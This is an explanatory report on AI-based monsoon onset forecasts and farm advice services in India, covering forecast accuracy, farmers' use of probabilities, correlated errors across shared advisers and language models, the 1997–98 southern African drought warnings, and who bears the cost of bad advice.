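Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood, and precautions cost each farmer 1,000 rupees and save 5,000 if the flood comes. Taking them gains each farmer 3,000 rupees on average. But a trial in a year with a flood would show a gain of 4,000, and a trial in a year without one would show a loss of 1,000. Adding farmers to the trial would not help, because the same flood hits or misses all of them. Only trials over many years and regions would give the right average.

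Even a correctly calculated average profit can mislead about whether a forecast helped a farmer. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower expected yield. She earns slightly less in most years but avoids a disaster in a few, so the forecast has helped her even though her average income has fallen.

Aitken and colleagues propose counting the farmers who change their decisions instead. If the forecast is calibrated and already includes what farmers know, a farmer who understands it will change her plan only when the new plan is better for her on average. Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on many other things.

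Farmers may change their plans because they misread a forecast or trusted a bad one. Researchers can therefore count changed decisions as benefits only if they have separately checked the forecast's accuracy and the farmers' understanding of it.

### How the 2025 forecasts worked

The researchers built the Indian forecasts in three steps:

1. They used more than a century of the India Meteorological Department's rainfall records to estimate when the rains start in each area, and updated the odds as the season went on.
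2. They took rainfall predictions from two AI models, NeuralGCM and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS.
3. They fitted a statistical model that combined all of this into the chance of the rains starting in each of the next four weeks, or later.

The rains counted as having started only if five wet days in a row brought at least the usual amount for the place and no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. This definition suits farmers because it excludes false starts, but it makes the start of the rains hard to forecast. To recognise a true start four weeks ahead, a model would have to predict rain about 60 days ahead, which current AI models can't do with any skill. The blended model therefore also uses past rainfall, giving less weight to a predicted wet spell if rain at that time of year has often been a false start.

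The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *एआई-आधारित मानसून पूर्वानुमान योजना* (2025), a Hindi-language reply to parliament, gives the number of recipients of the forecasts as 38,845,214. They lived in parts of 13 states and received weekly texts in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bengali or Punjabi. The state of Odisha also sent the forecasts to nearly a million farmers as recorded voice messages.

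That year's monsoon was a good test of the forecasts. It reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, but had stalled by 29 May and did not move north again for more than two weeks. Press reports had led people to expect an early season. According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), the AI forecasts predicted the pause three weeks ahead, and no other forecast available to farmers did. The commission's secretariat belongs to the same University of Chicago lab as several of the forecast's developers, so the commission is not a neutral judge, but the developers posted each forecast publicly as they produced it.

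### How accurate they were

Aitken and colleagues measured accuracy partly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does.

In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blended model scored about 15% better than the evolving-expectations baseline on forecasts for the coming week. Its advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted to four weeks. On data from 1965 to 1978, the gains were smaller and lasted to three weeks. The AI models had trained on weather data from most of the 2000 to 2024 period, which could have inflated their scores, though the researchers found no sign that it had.

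In 2025 the blended model scored about 20% better than the plain historical average. The average did unusually badly that year because of the pause, so the 20% reflects the baseline's poor year as much as the forecast's skill. The model was about as accurate as in a normal year. It also beat the evolving-expectations baseline, which is the fairer test.

The scores leave out forecasts sent after the monsoon had already started. In seven of the 28 areas that got forecasts, the monsoon's true start, by the researchers' definition, came before the first text went out. Farmers there could still receive forecasts, because messages continued until the weather office declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of an area. Excluding these forecasts is reasonable when judging the model, but an evaluation of the service should count them.

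Each area was also a two-degree square, roughly 200 km on a side, and the rains can start at quite different times within it.

### How many farmers changed their plans

The ministry reports that between 31% and 52% of farmers in phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar adjusted their planting decisions. Most changed the timing of land preparation or sowing, and some changed their crops or inputs.

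These shares are far higher than the two in a hundred who bought lime because of a text message. Changing a sowing date is free, so some of the difference may be real. But the farmers reported their own behaviour to government call centres, and the surveys had no comparison group. The ministry also doesn't specify whether the shares are of all the farmers it called or only of those who remembered the message.

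The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth describes one recipient, Parasnath Tiwari of Madhya Pradesh, who prepared his land earlier and switched to more profitable crops because the forecast convinced him the season would be long enough. He also shared the forecasts with his neighbours.

The economist Michael Kremer, who helped develop the programme, said it was likely to earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent. The Innovation Commission puts the total cost at 2.7 cents per farmer, so a hundredfold return would require an average gain of only $2.70. Four randomised trials of other forecast or advice services found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, which makes the estimate more plausible. However, Kremer made it before the researchers had done their own surveys of what the 2025 farmers did, and he sits on the board of Precision Development,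 which led the design of the messages.

### Voice calls and texts in Odisha

In Odisha, the organisers assigned the voice calls at random. Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a comparison between 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) where farmers got both calls and texts, and 61 where they got only texts. Interviewers phoned 1,007 farmers in the first group and 1,051 in the second to ask whether they remembered, understood and used the forecast, and how their crops did.

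Precision Development lists the trial as completed, but its public entry gives no findings. The findings will measure the effect of adding calls to texts, not the effect of the forecasts, because both groups received the forecasts. The two effects would be nearly the same if hardly anyone read the texts. The trial could also miss modest effects. If 30% of farmers in the text-only blocks changed their plans, a sample of this size could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points at best.

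Precision Development also surveyed Odisha farmers to monitor the service. It deliberately oversampled farmers who had answered and listened to past calls, so a simple average of the survey answers would make the service look more popular than it was.

### The 2026 season

On 15 May 2026, the India Meteorological Department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, by 26 May. It arrived on 4 June, three days later than normal (India Meteorological Department, *Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala, today the 4th June, 2026*, 2026). The department did not change its forecast to "around 4th June" until 2 June, a week after the first date (The Wire, 2026).

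In *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) argue that if a forecast can be wrong by nine days for a whole state, the error for a single field must be larger. About half of India's farmland depends on rain alone, where a mistake of that size can mean farmers pay to sow twice.

They are probably right that a single field is harder to forecast. But Aitken and colleagues note that the Kerala date has little correlation with when the rains start in the rest of the country. In 2025 the monsoon reached Kerala early and then stalled, so a farmer further north who planned around the Kerala date would have gone wrong even though the date was correct. A headline date is the forecast people are most likely to hear, but it doesn't tell most farmers when the rains will start where they farm.

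On 11 May the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI model for forecasting the local start of the monsoon. It covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory, mostly in areas that rely on rain. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that the model combines AI with conventional weather models and gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. A block is much smaller than the areas in the 2025 forecasts, which would help farmers if the accuracy holds up at that scale.

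The number of farmers who received AI forecasts in 2026 is unclear. The government planned to send the new forecasts through the agriculture ministry's software and Agri Stack, its digital platform for farm services. In August, the official count of farmers reached by AI weather and monsoon advisories was 52.8 million, 14 million more than received the 2025 texts. Some of those 14 million may have been new in 2026, but the 52.8 million could also include the 9.45 million farmers who got forecasts in a 2024 pilot.

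No published score appears to exist for the 2026 block forecasts. A useful score would compare them with the evolving-expectations baseline in each block and include forecasts that arrived too late.

A single number can also make a forecast sound milder than it is, as happened that season. On 29 May the department forecast total rainfall at 90% of the long-term average. Its probabilities, quoted by Saha and colleagues, were 60% for a deficient season and 84% for below-normal rain or worse.

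By July the government was also giving instructions. The agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, said the late monsoon had hurt soybean and cotton sowing, and that farmers had been told to switch to crops that mature faster and need less water, such as maize, pearl millet and green gram, according to The Pioneer's *Monsoon rains to pick up in July, boost kharif crop sowing*. This was probably good advice for farmers without irrigation, but a farmer with a reliable well may have had no reason to give up cotton.

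### When farmers misread the odds

Probabilities help only people who can use them. A farmer might take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain on 30% of the fields, or for 30% of the day. Others treat anything below 50% as "no".

A farmer who rounds a probability to a yes or no can end up worse off than if she had received an instruction. The farmer without irrigation in the example above should wait if the chance of a false start is more than 20%. If she hears "30%" and takes it to mean that the rain will last, she plants and loses 1,000 rupees more, on average, than if someone had told her to wait. The proof that probabilities are at least as good as a yes or no does not apply to farmers who round this way.

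Aitken and colleagues accept that understanding varies with wording and context. The 2025 team ran focus groups and tested different versions of the messages with farmers. The Karnataka coffee growers responded to the stated odds in forecasting games, but hearing the odds in the real service did not make farmers noticeably more forgiving of a false alarm.

### When farmers want to be told what to do

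Some farmers may have good reason to want an instruction, because turning a probability into a planting date takes knowledge of crops and soils that the forecast doesn't contain. In *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025), Arun Shanker, a plant scientist at India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture, argues that the forecast messages should also cover soil moisture, heat stress and the stage of the crop. He says a wrong early forecast can kill seedlings and force farmers to sow again.

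Adding all of this would make the texts harder to read, and sending more messages can reduce the attention farmers give them. The Innovation Commission notes that farmers in Maharashtra who received up to a hundred messages a month, covering weather, prices and crop advice, showed no change in behaviour. The commission still expects forecasts to do more good when they come with farm advice, and calls for trials of how to combine the two.

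One compromise is conditional advice, such as "If you cannot irrigate, wait another week. If you can, it is reasonable to sow now." This gives each farmer an instruction without assuming that all farms are alike. It also keeps some variety in what farmers do, which limits the damage if the forecast is wrong for everyone.

A chatbot could go further by asking a farmer about irrigation, seed costs and savings, then applying the cost-loss rule for her. Aitken and colleagues assumed that the forecaster can't give personal advice, but a chatbot could. It would have to ask the right questions, and Collis and colleagues listed this among the things language models still needed to do better. The farmer would also again depend on a recommendation whose reasoning she might not check.

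### Doses and other decisions without much choice

Probabilities are most useful when the right answer depends on something the farmer knows and the adviser doesn't. The safe concentration of an insecticide doesn't depend on anything only the farmer knows. If the label gives 0.5 ml per litre, it doesn't help to tell her there is a 70% chance that this dose is correct. An adviser that is unsure of the dose should tell her to read the label or ask an agronomist. Pesticide also drifts onto neighbours' land and stays on food, so the farmer's tolerance for risk is not the only one that matters.

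The cost-loss rule works well for deciding whether to spray at all, because the farmer can weigh the price of the spray against the chance that the pest will do serious damage. An adviser could give her the odds for that decision and a plain instruction for the dose.

Fertiliser is an intermediate case. The profitable amount depends on the farmer's budget and on how the season turns out, as the losses from Kenya's official package showed. She therefore has good reason to want the range of likely returns as well as a recommended amount. The Nigerian trial by Chamberlin and colleagues should show whether knowing that range improves farmers' decisions.

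## When the same advice is wrong for many farmers at once

If a text message gives a million farmers the wrong planting date, each loses as much seed as she would if she were the only one misled. But she will find it harder to get help, because neighbours who followed the same text will have lost their seed too and can't lend her any.

A correlated error is a mistake that reaches many people at once because their advice comes from the same source. It concentrates harm in a few very bad seasons without raising the average number of farmers harmed. This creates systemic risk, the chance of losses so widespread that they strain neighbours, lenders, insurers and the state at the same time.

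### The same average, a different spread

Suppose *n* farmers follow some advice and each has a chance *p* of being harmed by it in a given season. Let *r* be the correlation between any two farmers' harm. It is 0 if one farmer's loss says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always lose together. The average share of farmers harmed is *p*, whatever the value of *r*. The variance of that share is

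p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The formula comes from counting each farmer as 1 if the advice harms her and 0 if it doesn't. One farmer's count has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* individual variances, plus r × p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of farmers. Dividing this by n² gives the variance of the share harmed. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far that share strays from *p* in a typical season.

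Here are the results for a million farmers and a 5% chance of harm:

| Errors | r | Standard deviation of the share harmed | Farmers harmed in a season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.02 percentage points | About 50,000, give or take 220 |
| Partly shared | 0.1 | 6.9 percentage points | 50,000 on average, give or take 69,000 |
| One shared error | 1 | 21.8 percentage points | Nobody in 19 seasons out of 20, everybody in the other |

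If each harmed farmer loses 5,000 rupees, the average loss is 250 million rupees a season in all three rows.

The correlation between farmers would be 0.1 if they were divided evenly among ten advisers, each wrong for all its users in 5% of seasons, and the advisers' mistakes were unrelated. No adviser would be wrong in about 60% of seasons, but in the rest at least 100,000 farmers would be harmed in the same season.

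When errors are independent, adding farmers makes the share harmed more predictable, which is why insurance works. If errors are correlated, this benefit runs out as more farmers are added. At a correlation of r = 0.1, the share harmed among a million farmers is no more predictable than among ten farmers with independent errors. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a survey, makes the spread for a million farmers about 100 times as wide as independent errors would.

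### Separate services built from the same parts

When a broadcast text message gives bad advice, the common source of the errors is obvious. Chatbots write a separate answer for each farmer, so their errors look independent. Some are, such as those caused by a misheard word, but others come from parts that many services share.

The AIEP programme shows how much separate services can have in common. Its five teams included an international rice research institute, an Indian farm-technology start-up and a subsidiary of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom. According to Collis and colleagues, all five built on the same general design and drew on many of the same kinds of source:

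| Shared part | Example | Who would get the error |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Manuals from CGIAR, a global network of farm research centres, or from Kenya's KALRO | Anyone whose question leads to that passage, in any service that loaded it |
| Soil map | iSDA's maps of Kenya | Users of the AIEP services that took the maps, and perhaps of iSDA's own Virtual Agronomist |
| Weather feed | Forecasts from a national weather office | Everyone in the area who asks when to plant |
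| Translation | Google's and Bhashini's systems | Hindi speakers who use certain spellings |
| Chatbot software | Gooey.ai | Users of FarmerChat and of a Kenyan WhatsApp service |

The last of these services started quickly because Gooey.ai could reuse work it had partly done with Digital Green, first in Malawi and then in Kenya. Reusing it was a sensible way to save money, but a fault in that work could affect farmers in several countries.

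Switching suppliers does not always remove a shared error. Google's and Bhashini's systems both translated paddy as "money".

Collis and colleagues recommend a common collection of documents that any service could use, because each team spent a lot of time finding and checking documents, often repeating another team's work. CGIAR, Digital Green and the information service CABI are already working on one, called GAIA. In the formula, such a collection would probably lower *p*, because more checkers could go over each document, and raise *r*. An outdated dose in the collection would reach every service that used it, but so would the correction.

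### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An operator could try to reduce the correlation by using a different language model from everyone else. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this would help. It uses data from two public leaderboards where models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions, and considers only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

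On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered questions with up to ten options, and pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

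Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also matched more often, even across companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that models' wrong answers are systematically correlated.

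The comparison with chance probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Exam writers include wrong answers meant to tempt people, so even models built entirely separately would often choose the same one. This could also explain part of the link with accuracy, because the questions good models still get wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. The questions were also not about farming.

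The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't a value for *r* either. It still matters to a farmer who asks a second chatbot to check the first, because if both are wrong, the second will often repeat the same mistake and she will take this as confirmation. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern has held, their remaining mistakes overlap more.

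Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to screen job applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of its own ranking. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none. Any competent screener would presumably have rejected some of those applicants, but the result still suggests that using several models removes much of the correlation, though far from all of it.

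### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that harm can result when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, firms compete to hire from the same pool of applicants, and each firm does better individually if it uses the most accurate algorithm available. But if they all use it, they all overlook the same good applicants, one of whom a firm might have spotted using its own, slightly worse judgement. The firms can end up with worse employees overall than if none had used the algorithm.

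Later work is less pessimistic about monoculture. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg (2024) that it can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those the shared algorithm favours can choose between several offers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how far total welfare can fall in a hiring market when everyone acts in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in the setting it studies.

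This reassurance applies poorly to farm advice. When an algorithm wrongly rejects a job applicant, somebody else gets the job, so much of one person's loss is another's gain. But when a wrong dose kills a crop, there is less food in total, even if other farmers get a better price for theirs.

### The drought warnings of 1997–98

Before September 1997, southern Africa had several competing seasonal rain forecasts, and officials did not know which to trust. That month, forecasters from across the region met in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on a single forecast to replace them. Anthony Patt, who later worked with Zimbabwean farmers on using forecasts, describes what followed in a chapter published by Tudor Rose.

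A strong El Niño was under way, a warming of the Pacific Ocean that often brings drought to southern Africa. For Zimbabwe's main rains, from January to March, forecasters at the meeting gave a 50% chance of below-normal rain, 35% of near-normal and 15% of above-normal. These categories were the driest, middle and wettest thirds of past years, so without a forecast each would have had a chance of about 33%.

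The public heard much stronger warnings. The press wrote of the "mother of all El Niños" and catastrophic crop failure. Farmers Weekly's *El Nino threatens SA maize crop* (1997) reported that South Africa's agriculture minister feared the country could lose up to half its maize. The Los Angeles Times' *Expected Drought Fuels Famine Fear* reported that famine experts in Johannesburg expected five million people in the region to need food aid.

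The practical advice differed between countries. South Africa's maize producers' organisation told farmers to plant later. FAO's *ZIMBABWE (17 November)*, a bulletin from the UN's food and agriculture agency, reported that farmers in Zimbabwe were advised to plant early and use drought-resistant seed. By December, South Africa had already had above-average rain. Mail & Guardian's *El Niño weakening?* (1997) reported that one expert called the threat exaggerated, while the country's top agriculture official still told farmers to prepare, for example by keeping fewer animals.

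Zimbabwe's farmers planted about 20% less land than average, according to *Slowdown of Rainfall and High Temperatures Increase Risk of Crop Stress* (1998), a bulletin from the US-funded Famine Early Warning System. FAO estimated a fall of 25% to 30% from 1997, a slightly better year than average. South African farmers also planted significantly less. In Malawi, farmers planted more cassava and sweet potato, probably because of the warnings.

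Then heavy rain fell in January. By the end of February much of Zimbabwe had received 80% to 100% of its normal rainfall for the season, according to FEWS's *Favorable Weather in Eastern Africa* (1998), though most of it had come in that month and the south stayed dry. Mozambique expected a harvest at least as good as the year before, and Malawi's government expected 27% more maize. But Zambia's maize harvest fell 43%, which FAO's *Foodcrops & Shortages 09/98* (1998) attributes to El Niño weather. The south of Zambia was too dry, as feared, but in the north heavy rain washed away some crops.

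People in Zimbabwe blamed the weather service for misleading farmers into planting too little. But the official forecast had given near-normal rain a 35% chance, so the near-normal rain that fell was little evidence against it. *Global Impacts and Regional Actions* (Buizer, Foster and Lund, 2000) reports that the regional forecast for October to December was right in about 50% of places, compared with 33% for guessing. All three authors worked for the American agency that helped organise the meeting. The paper also lists problems that participants raised after the season, including that the media had overstated how certain the forecast was and that some users confused below-normal rain with drought.

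Patt says that many farmers took the forecast to mean there would be no rain at all. He and his colleagues later used games to test whether almost 100 farmers from seven communities could use the odds, and the same Tudor Rose chapter describes the results. In one game, "planting" maize paid five Zimbabwean dollars if a roulette wheel landed on good rains and nothing if it landed on drought. Millet paid three dollars for good rains and two for drought. Farmers changed their choices as the odds changed. With these payoffs, maize is the better bet only when good rains have more than a 50% chance. The 1997 forecast had given a 50% chance of near-normal or better rain, so a farmer who treated that as "good rains" would have had no reason to prefer either crop.

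### How much of the loss came from the forecast

Zimbabwe harvested 1.47 million tonnes of maize in 1998, a third less than the 2.2 million of the year before. FAO's *Foodcrops & Shortages 11/98* (1998) attributes the fall to erratic El Niño rainfall and does not mention the warnings.

The planting figures suggest a more complicated story. If farmers planted 25% to 30% less land, the harvest from each planted hectare fell by only about 5% to 11%, so most of the missing maize came from land that farmers never planted. Had they planted that land and got the same yield from it, they would have harvested another 0.5 to 0.6 million tonnes. This is the most that the warnings could have cost, and the true figure is probably much lower. (It is also a rough one, because the planting estimate may cover other crops as well as maize.)

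One reason to expect a lower figure is that the rains also came late. FAO's *ZIMBABWE (11 February)* attributes the reduced planting to both late rains and repeated drought warnings. Tufts Now (2024) reports that Erin Coughlan de Perez and co-authors found a similar pattern in later data, with farmers in Lesotho and parts of South Africa planting less maize and sorghum when an El Niño coincides with a dry start to the season. When farmers see dry soil and also hear a drought warning, the records cannot separate the two reasons for planting less.

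Another reason is that many small farmers seem to have ignored the forecast. Phillips, Makaudze and Unganai (2001), in *Current and potential use of climate forecasts for resource-poor farmers in Zimbabwe*, surveyed farmers in the communal areas, where most smallholders live. Most did not act on the forecast, even when they expected a dry season. Almost all used traditional signs to make their own forecasts, which generally agreed with the official one. So some farmers who cut back might have done so even without an official warning.

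This is hard to reconcile with Patt's account, in which many subsistence farmers planted only a small part of their fields, "either by choice or because they were unable to obtain credit". But a bank that expects a drought can refuse loans to farmers who have never heard the forecast or don't believe it. The national planting figures also include large commercial farms, which the survey left out. The warnings could have reduced planting substantially even if most small farmers took no notice of them.

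I think the shared warning helped make the harvest smaller, but nobody can say by how much. The case shows how a moderate forecast can become a strong common message before it reaches farmers, and how a few lenders can pass an adviser's mistake on to many people.

The following season the forecasters erred in the other direction. They predicted above-average rain in southern Africa for January to March 1999, but less than average fell, according to Roger Blench, writing for the British think tank ODI (1999).

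### The arithmetic of exposure

The damage from one shared mistake can be estimated by multiplying three numbers:

exposure = reach × added take-up × loss per farmer when the advice is wrong

Added take-up excludes farmers who would have done the same without the advice. Exposure is what the mistake costs if it happens. The average cost per season is exposure multiplied by the chance of the mistake.

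The table uses the 38.8 million farmers who received India's monsoon texts in 2025 and the 300,000 users of Bharat-VISTAAR. The loss of 5,000 rupees per farmer is invented.

| Adviser | Reach | Added take-up | Farmers misled | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast text | 38.8 million | 2% | 776,000 | 3.9 billion rupees |
| Chatbot at its present size | 300,000 | 33% | 99,000 | 0.5 billion rupees |
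| Chatbot with the text's reach | 38.8 million | 33% | 12.8 million | 64 billion rupees |

The 2% comes from the East African lime experiments. The 33% is a high guess, since the survey of Kenyan chatbot users fits 3% equally well. At 3%, a chatbot with the text's reach would have an exposure of 5.8 billion rupees, not much more than the text's.

The 2% figure could also be far too low for a forecast. If the monsoon texts caused the changes of plan that at least 31% of surveyed farmers reported, a badly wrong text would have misled about 12 million farmers.

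Chatbot users ask about different things, so if one in ten asks about the affected crop, a mistake about it misleads a tenth as many farmers as the same mistake in a text sent to all of them. They also ask at different times, which gives the operator a chance to correct the answer before most of them have heard it. A text reaches everyone at about the same time, so the operator can correct it only by sending another.

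The formula leaves out non-farmers who change their behaviour, such as the Zimbabwean bankers. If lenders rely on the same forecast, exposure includes every farmer whose loan depends on it.

### When one shared adviser is still better

Farmers were making shared errors because of official advice long before chatbots. Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended the same fertiliser package across the country, and it lost money in Busia. An adviser that tailors its answers to each field could make farmers' mistakes less alike than that recommendation did. The danger is greatest where a new adviser reaches as many farmers as the ministry did and a much larger share of them follow its advice.

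Farmers' losses are correlated even without advice, because a drought hits neighbours together. Whether bad advice makes this worse depends on when it fails. After a false drought warning, like the one many Zimbabweans heard in 1997, farmers lose part of a harvest in a year when rain is adequate and others have grain to share or sell. A false forecast of good rain leads farmers to spend more on seed and fertiliser just before a drought, so they lose that money as well as their crops. Blench warns that the consequences could be particularly severe if small farmers put too much faith in a "good year" forecast.

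Farmers have their own ways of reducing the risk that all their crops fail together. Blench describes West African farmers who sow two or three times as the rains begin, vary the mix of crop varieties each time, and pull up seedlings that do not suit the season. A farmer who follows a forecast by sowing one variety on one date gives up this protection, even if the forecast is usually right.

Yet a good shared adviser can easily be better than many separate bad ones. Compare one adviser that has a 5% chance of harming all its million users in a season with a million separate sources of advice, each with a 10% chance of harming its one user:

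| | One shared adviser, 5% | Separate advice, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers harmed in an average season | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Farmers harmed in the worst season | 1,000,000 | A little over 100,000 |
| Chance that a given farmer is harmed at least once in 20 seasons | 64% | 88% |
| Total loss in the worst season, at 5,000 rupees each | 5 billion rupees | About 500 million rupees |

A farmer who would lose the same amount whether she failed alone or with her neighbours should prefer the shared adviser, because it halves her risk of failure from 0.10 to 0.05. But she may lose more when everyone fails together, since her neighbours can't lend her seed and there may be no other work. Suppose she loses *k* times as much in a common failure as she would if she failed alone. Measured in units of what she would lose alone, her average loss is 0.05 × *k* with the shared adviser and 0.10 with separate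 advice, so the shared adviser is better as long as *k* is less than 2. That may well be true for a family with savings, but *k* may be well above 2 for a family that would have to sell its only ox when everyone else is selling theirs.

An insurer or a government has more reason to prefer the separate advice, because it would pay out about 500 million rupees every year and could budget for that. With the shared adviser, it would pay nothing in most years, then need 5 billion at once. The shared adviser is cheaper in the long run, but only for an institution that can keep enough money in reserve or borrow it in time.

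Farmers could also take a middle course between these two extremes by using several advisers. If ten advisers each had a 5% risk and their mistakes were unrelated, farmers would keep the lower average loss, and a season in which everybody failed would be almost impossible. This is the r = 0.1 case, in which the share harmed typically differs from the average by 6.9 percentage points. If the correlation between the advisers' mistakes were 0.5, perhaps because several of them used the same model and soil map, the typical difference would be 16 points. Ten advisers would then spread the risk about as well as two unrelated ones.

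## Who pays when the advice is wrong

A farmer who follows a bad recommendation pays for the wasted seed and often has to repay the loan that bought it, while the adviser loses little more than the farmer's trust. If many farmers make the same mistake, wages and prices change, and part of the loss falls on labourers who own no land. Lenders, insurers and governments could take on some of the loss, but their schemes mostly respond to bad weather, so they may not cover a crop that bad advice ruins in a year of normal rain.

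### One failed sowing

In June 2017, farmers in Latur, a district in the dry Marathwada region of Maharashtra, received a series of bulletins based on the India Meteorological Department's forecasts. Village Square's *Farmers in Maharashtra fear loss of kharif harvest, blame Met department* gives the dates (kharif is the monsoon cropping season):

- 9 June: sow soybean and pearl millet; expect heavy rain.
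- 16 June: expect moderate rain; grow soybean and pigeon pea together.
- 20 June: sow cotton, black gram and green gram.
- 30 June: spray crops to help them survive the lack of water, and use sprinklers.
- 7 July: sow nothing for the next two weeks.

Good rain fell in the first half of June, then stopped for about three weeks. By the end of the month the young crops had started to fail. On 9 July the state's chief minister also asked farmers to wait to sow, but one local farmer estimated that they had already sown about 85% of Latur's crop. The district agriculture officer expected yields to fall by 15% to 50%.

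It isn't clear how much of this loss the bulletins caused, because farmers in Marathwada normally sow around mid-June and many would have sown then anyway. People also disagree about whether the advice was bad when it went out. Akshay Deoras, a private forecaster, said that the early showers came before the true monsoon and that the department failed to tell farmers this. A department official said that rainfall was satisfactory until 21 June and faded only after the 24th. But the bulletins cover the next five days, so the official's account doesn't fully excuse the advice of 20 June.

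Something similar happened to farmers around Khetia in Madhya Pradesh in July 2026. They sowed soybean, maize and cotton on schedule, relying on the department's forecasts, and the seed rotted in dry soil, according to Free Press Journal's *Monsoon Delay Rots Kharif Seeds, Farmers Face Heavy Losses* (2026). Some had already begun to sow again. Farmers complained that nobody was advising them what to do next, although the agriculture department has an office nearby.

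### What it costs a household

People's Archive of Rural India's *Marathwada's risky second sowing* and Firstpost's *Maharashtra farmers loan waiver* give figures for three farmers whose early crops failed in dry spells. Neither article connects the failures to advice, but a farmer who sowed too early because of a bulletin would face the same bills.

| Farmer | Cost | Rupees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
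| Ambadas Kakade, 83 | First sowing of one acre of cotton | 15,000 | People's Archive of Rural India |
| Same | Cabbage to replace it | 15,000 | Same |
| Same | Debts to a bank and a private lender | 800,000 | Same |
| Sahebrao Dasalkar, 49 | Loss on 1.5 acres of cotton | 25,000 | Same |
| Sudarshan Gotekar, 40 | Everything he spent on sowing that season | 150,000 | Firstpost |

Kakade has ten acres but could afford to replace the cotton on only one. If the cabbage failed too, he would lose 30,000 rupees on that acre. Leaving the damaged cotton in the ground was hardly better. Dasalkar expected two or three quintals (a quintal is 100 kg) from each acre he kept, compared with six to eight in a good year. At about 4,000 rupees a quintal, that is 8,000 to 12,000 rupees an acre, less than Kakade spent on sowing an acre.

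Gotekar and his wife had each borrowed 75,000 rupees from a bank, which had already restructured an earlier loan, and the crop they lost had cost the same amount as they had borrowed.

Farmers who sow twice also harvest late. In Marathwada, the second sowing comes in early August, about seven weeks after the first. Hindustan Times' *Damaged kharif crop, slow procurement leave farmers struggling to fund rabi sowing* (2026) reports that a late harvest leaves farmers less time to sell their crop and raise money for the rabi crop, which they grow in winter. A mistake in June can therefore shrink the winter crop as well.

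Journalists chose these few cases, so they may be worse than average. In *Shifting Seasons*, Kim Taveras (2025) used farm data from six African countries to estimate that a one-week delay in the start of the rains reduces yields by 2% and household consumption by 1%. Consumption presumably falls less because families borrow, sell animals or find other work. Losses were greater where early showers led farmers to plant before a dry spell, and on plots that women manage.

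### What the adviser loses

After the Latur bulletins, farmers from a village in nearby Beed district filed a police complaint accusing the weather department of colluding with seed and pesticide makers. A farmers' organisation threatened to lock up the department's Pune office. Village Square gives no evidence of collusion, but input sellers do gain when a sowing fails and farmers buy seed again.

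An adviser loses very little money by comparison. India's 2025 monsoon forecasts cost 2.7 cents (about 2.3 rupees) per farmer. Kakade's first sowing of one acre cost as much as sending a season of forecasts to about 6,500 farmers. An adviser that charges for its service would lose customers, but not much money. If the coffee growers' service in Karnataka charged the 25.55 rupees a month that farmers were willing to pay, it would lose about 300 rupees a year for each farmer who left after a false alarm.

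Staff may care a great deal about getting the advice right, and a public agency may suffer if its mistakes embarrass its minister, but neither gives the farmer her money back. An adviser that loses so little from a mistake also has little financial reason to pay for more checking.

### How a forecast changes labourers' wages

Farm labourers can lose from a forecast even if they never acted on it. Rosenzweig and Udry (2014), in *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle*, set out how this happens in a model of a village with two groups, farmers with land and labourers without any:

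1. The forecast comes out before planting.
2. Farmers decide how many people to hire for planting. They hire more after a forecast of good rain, because planting work pays off better in a wet year.
3. Each labourer decides whether to stay in the village or work elsewhere for the season. Labourers have different wages on offer outside, and those whose offer is above some cut-off leave. A forecast of good rain promises better harvest wages at home, which raises the cut-off, so more people stay.
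4. The planting wage settles at the level where farmers want to hire everyone who stayed. Both the demand for workers and the supply have risen, so the wage can go either way. If enough people stay, it falls.
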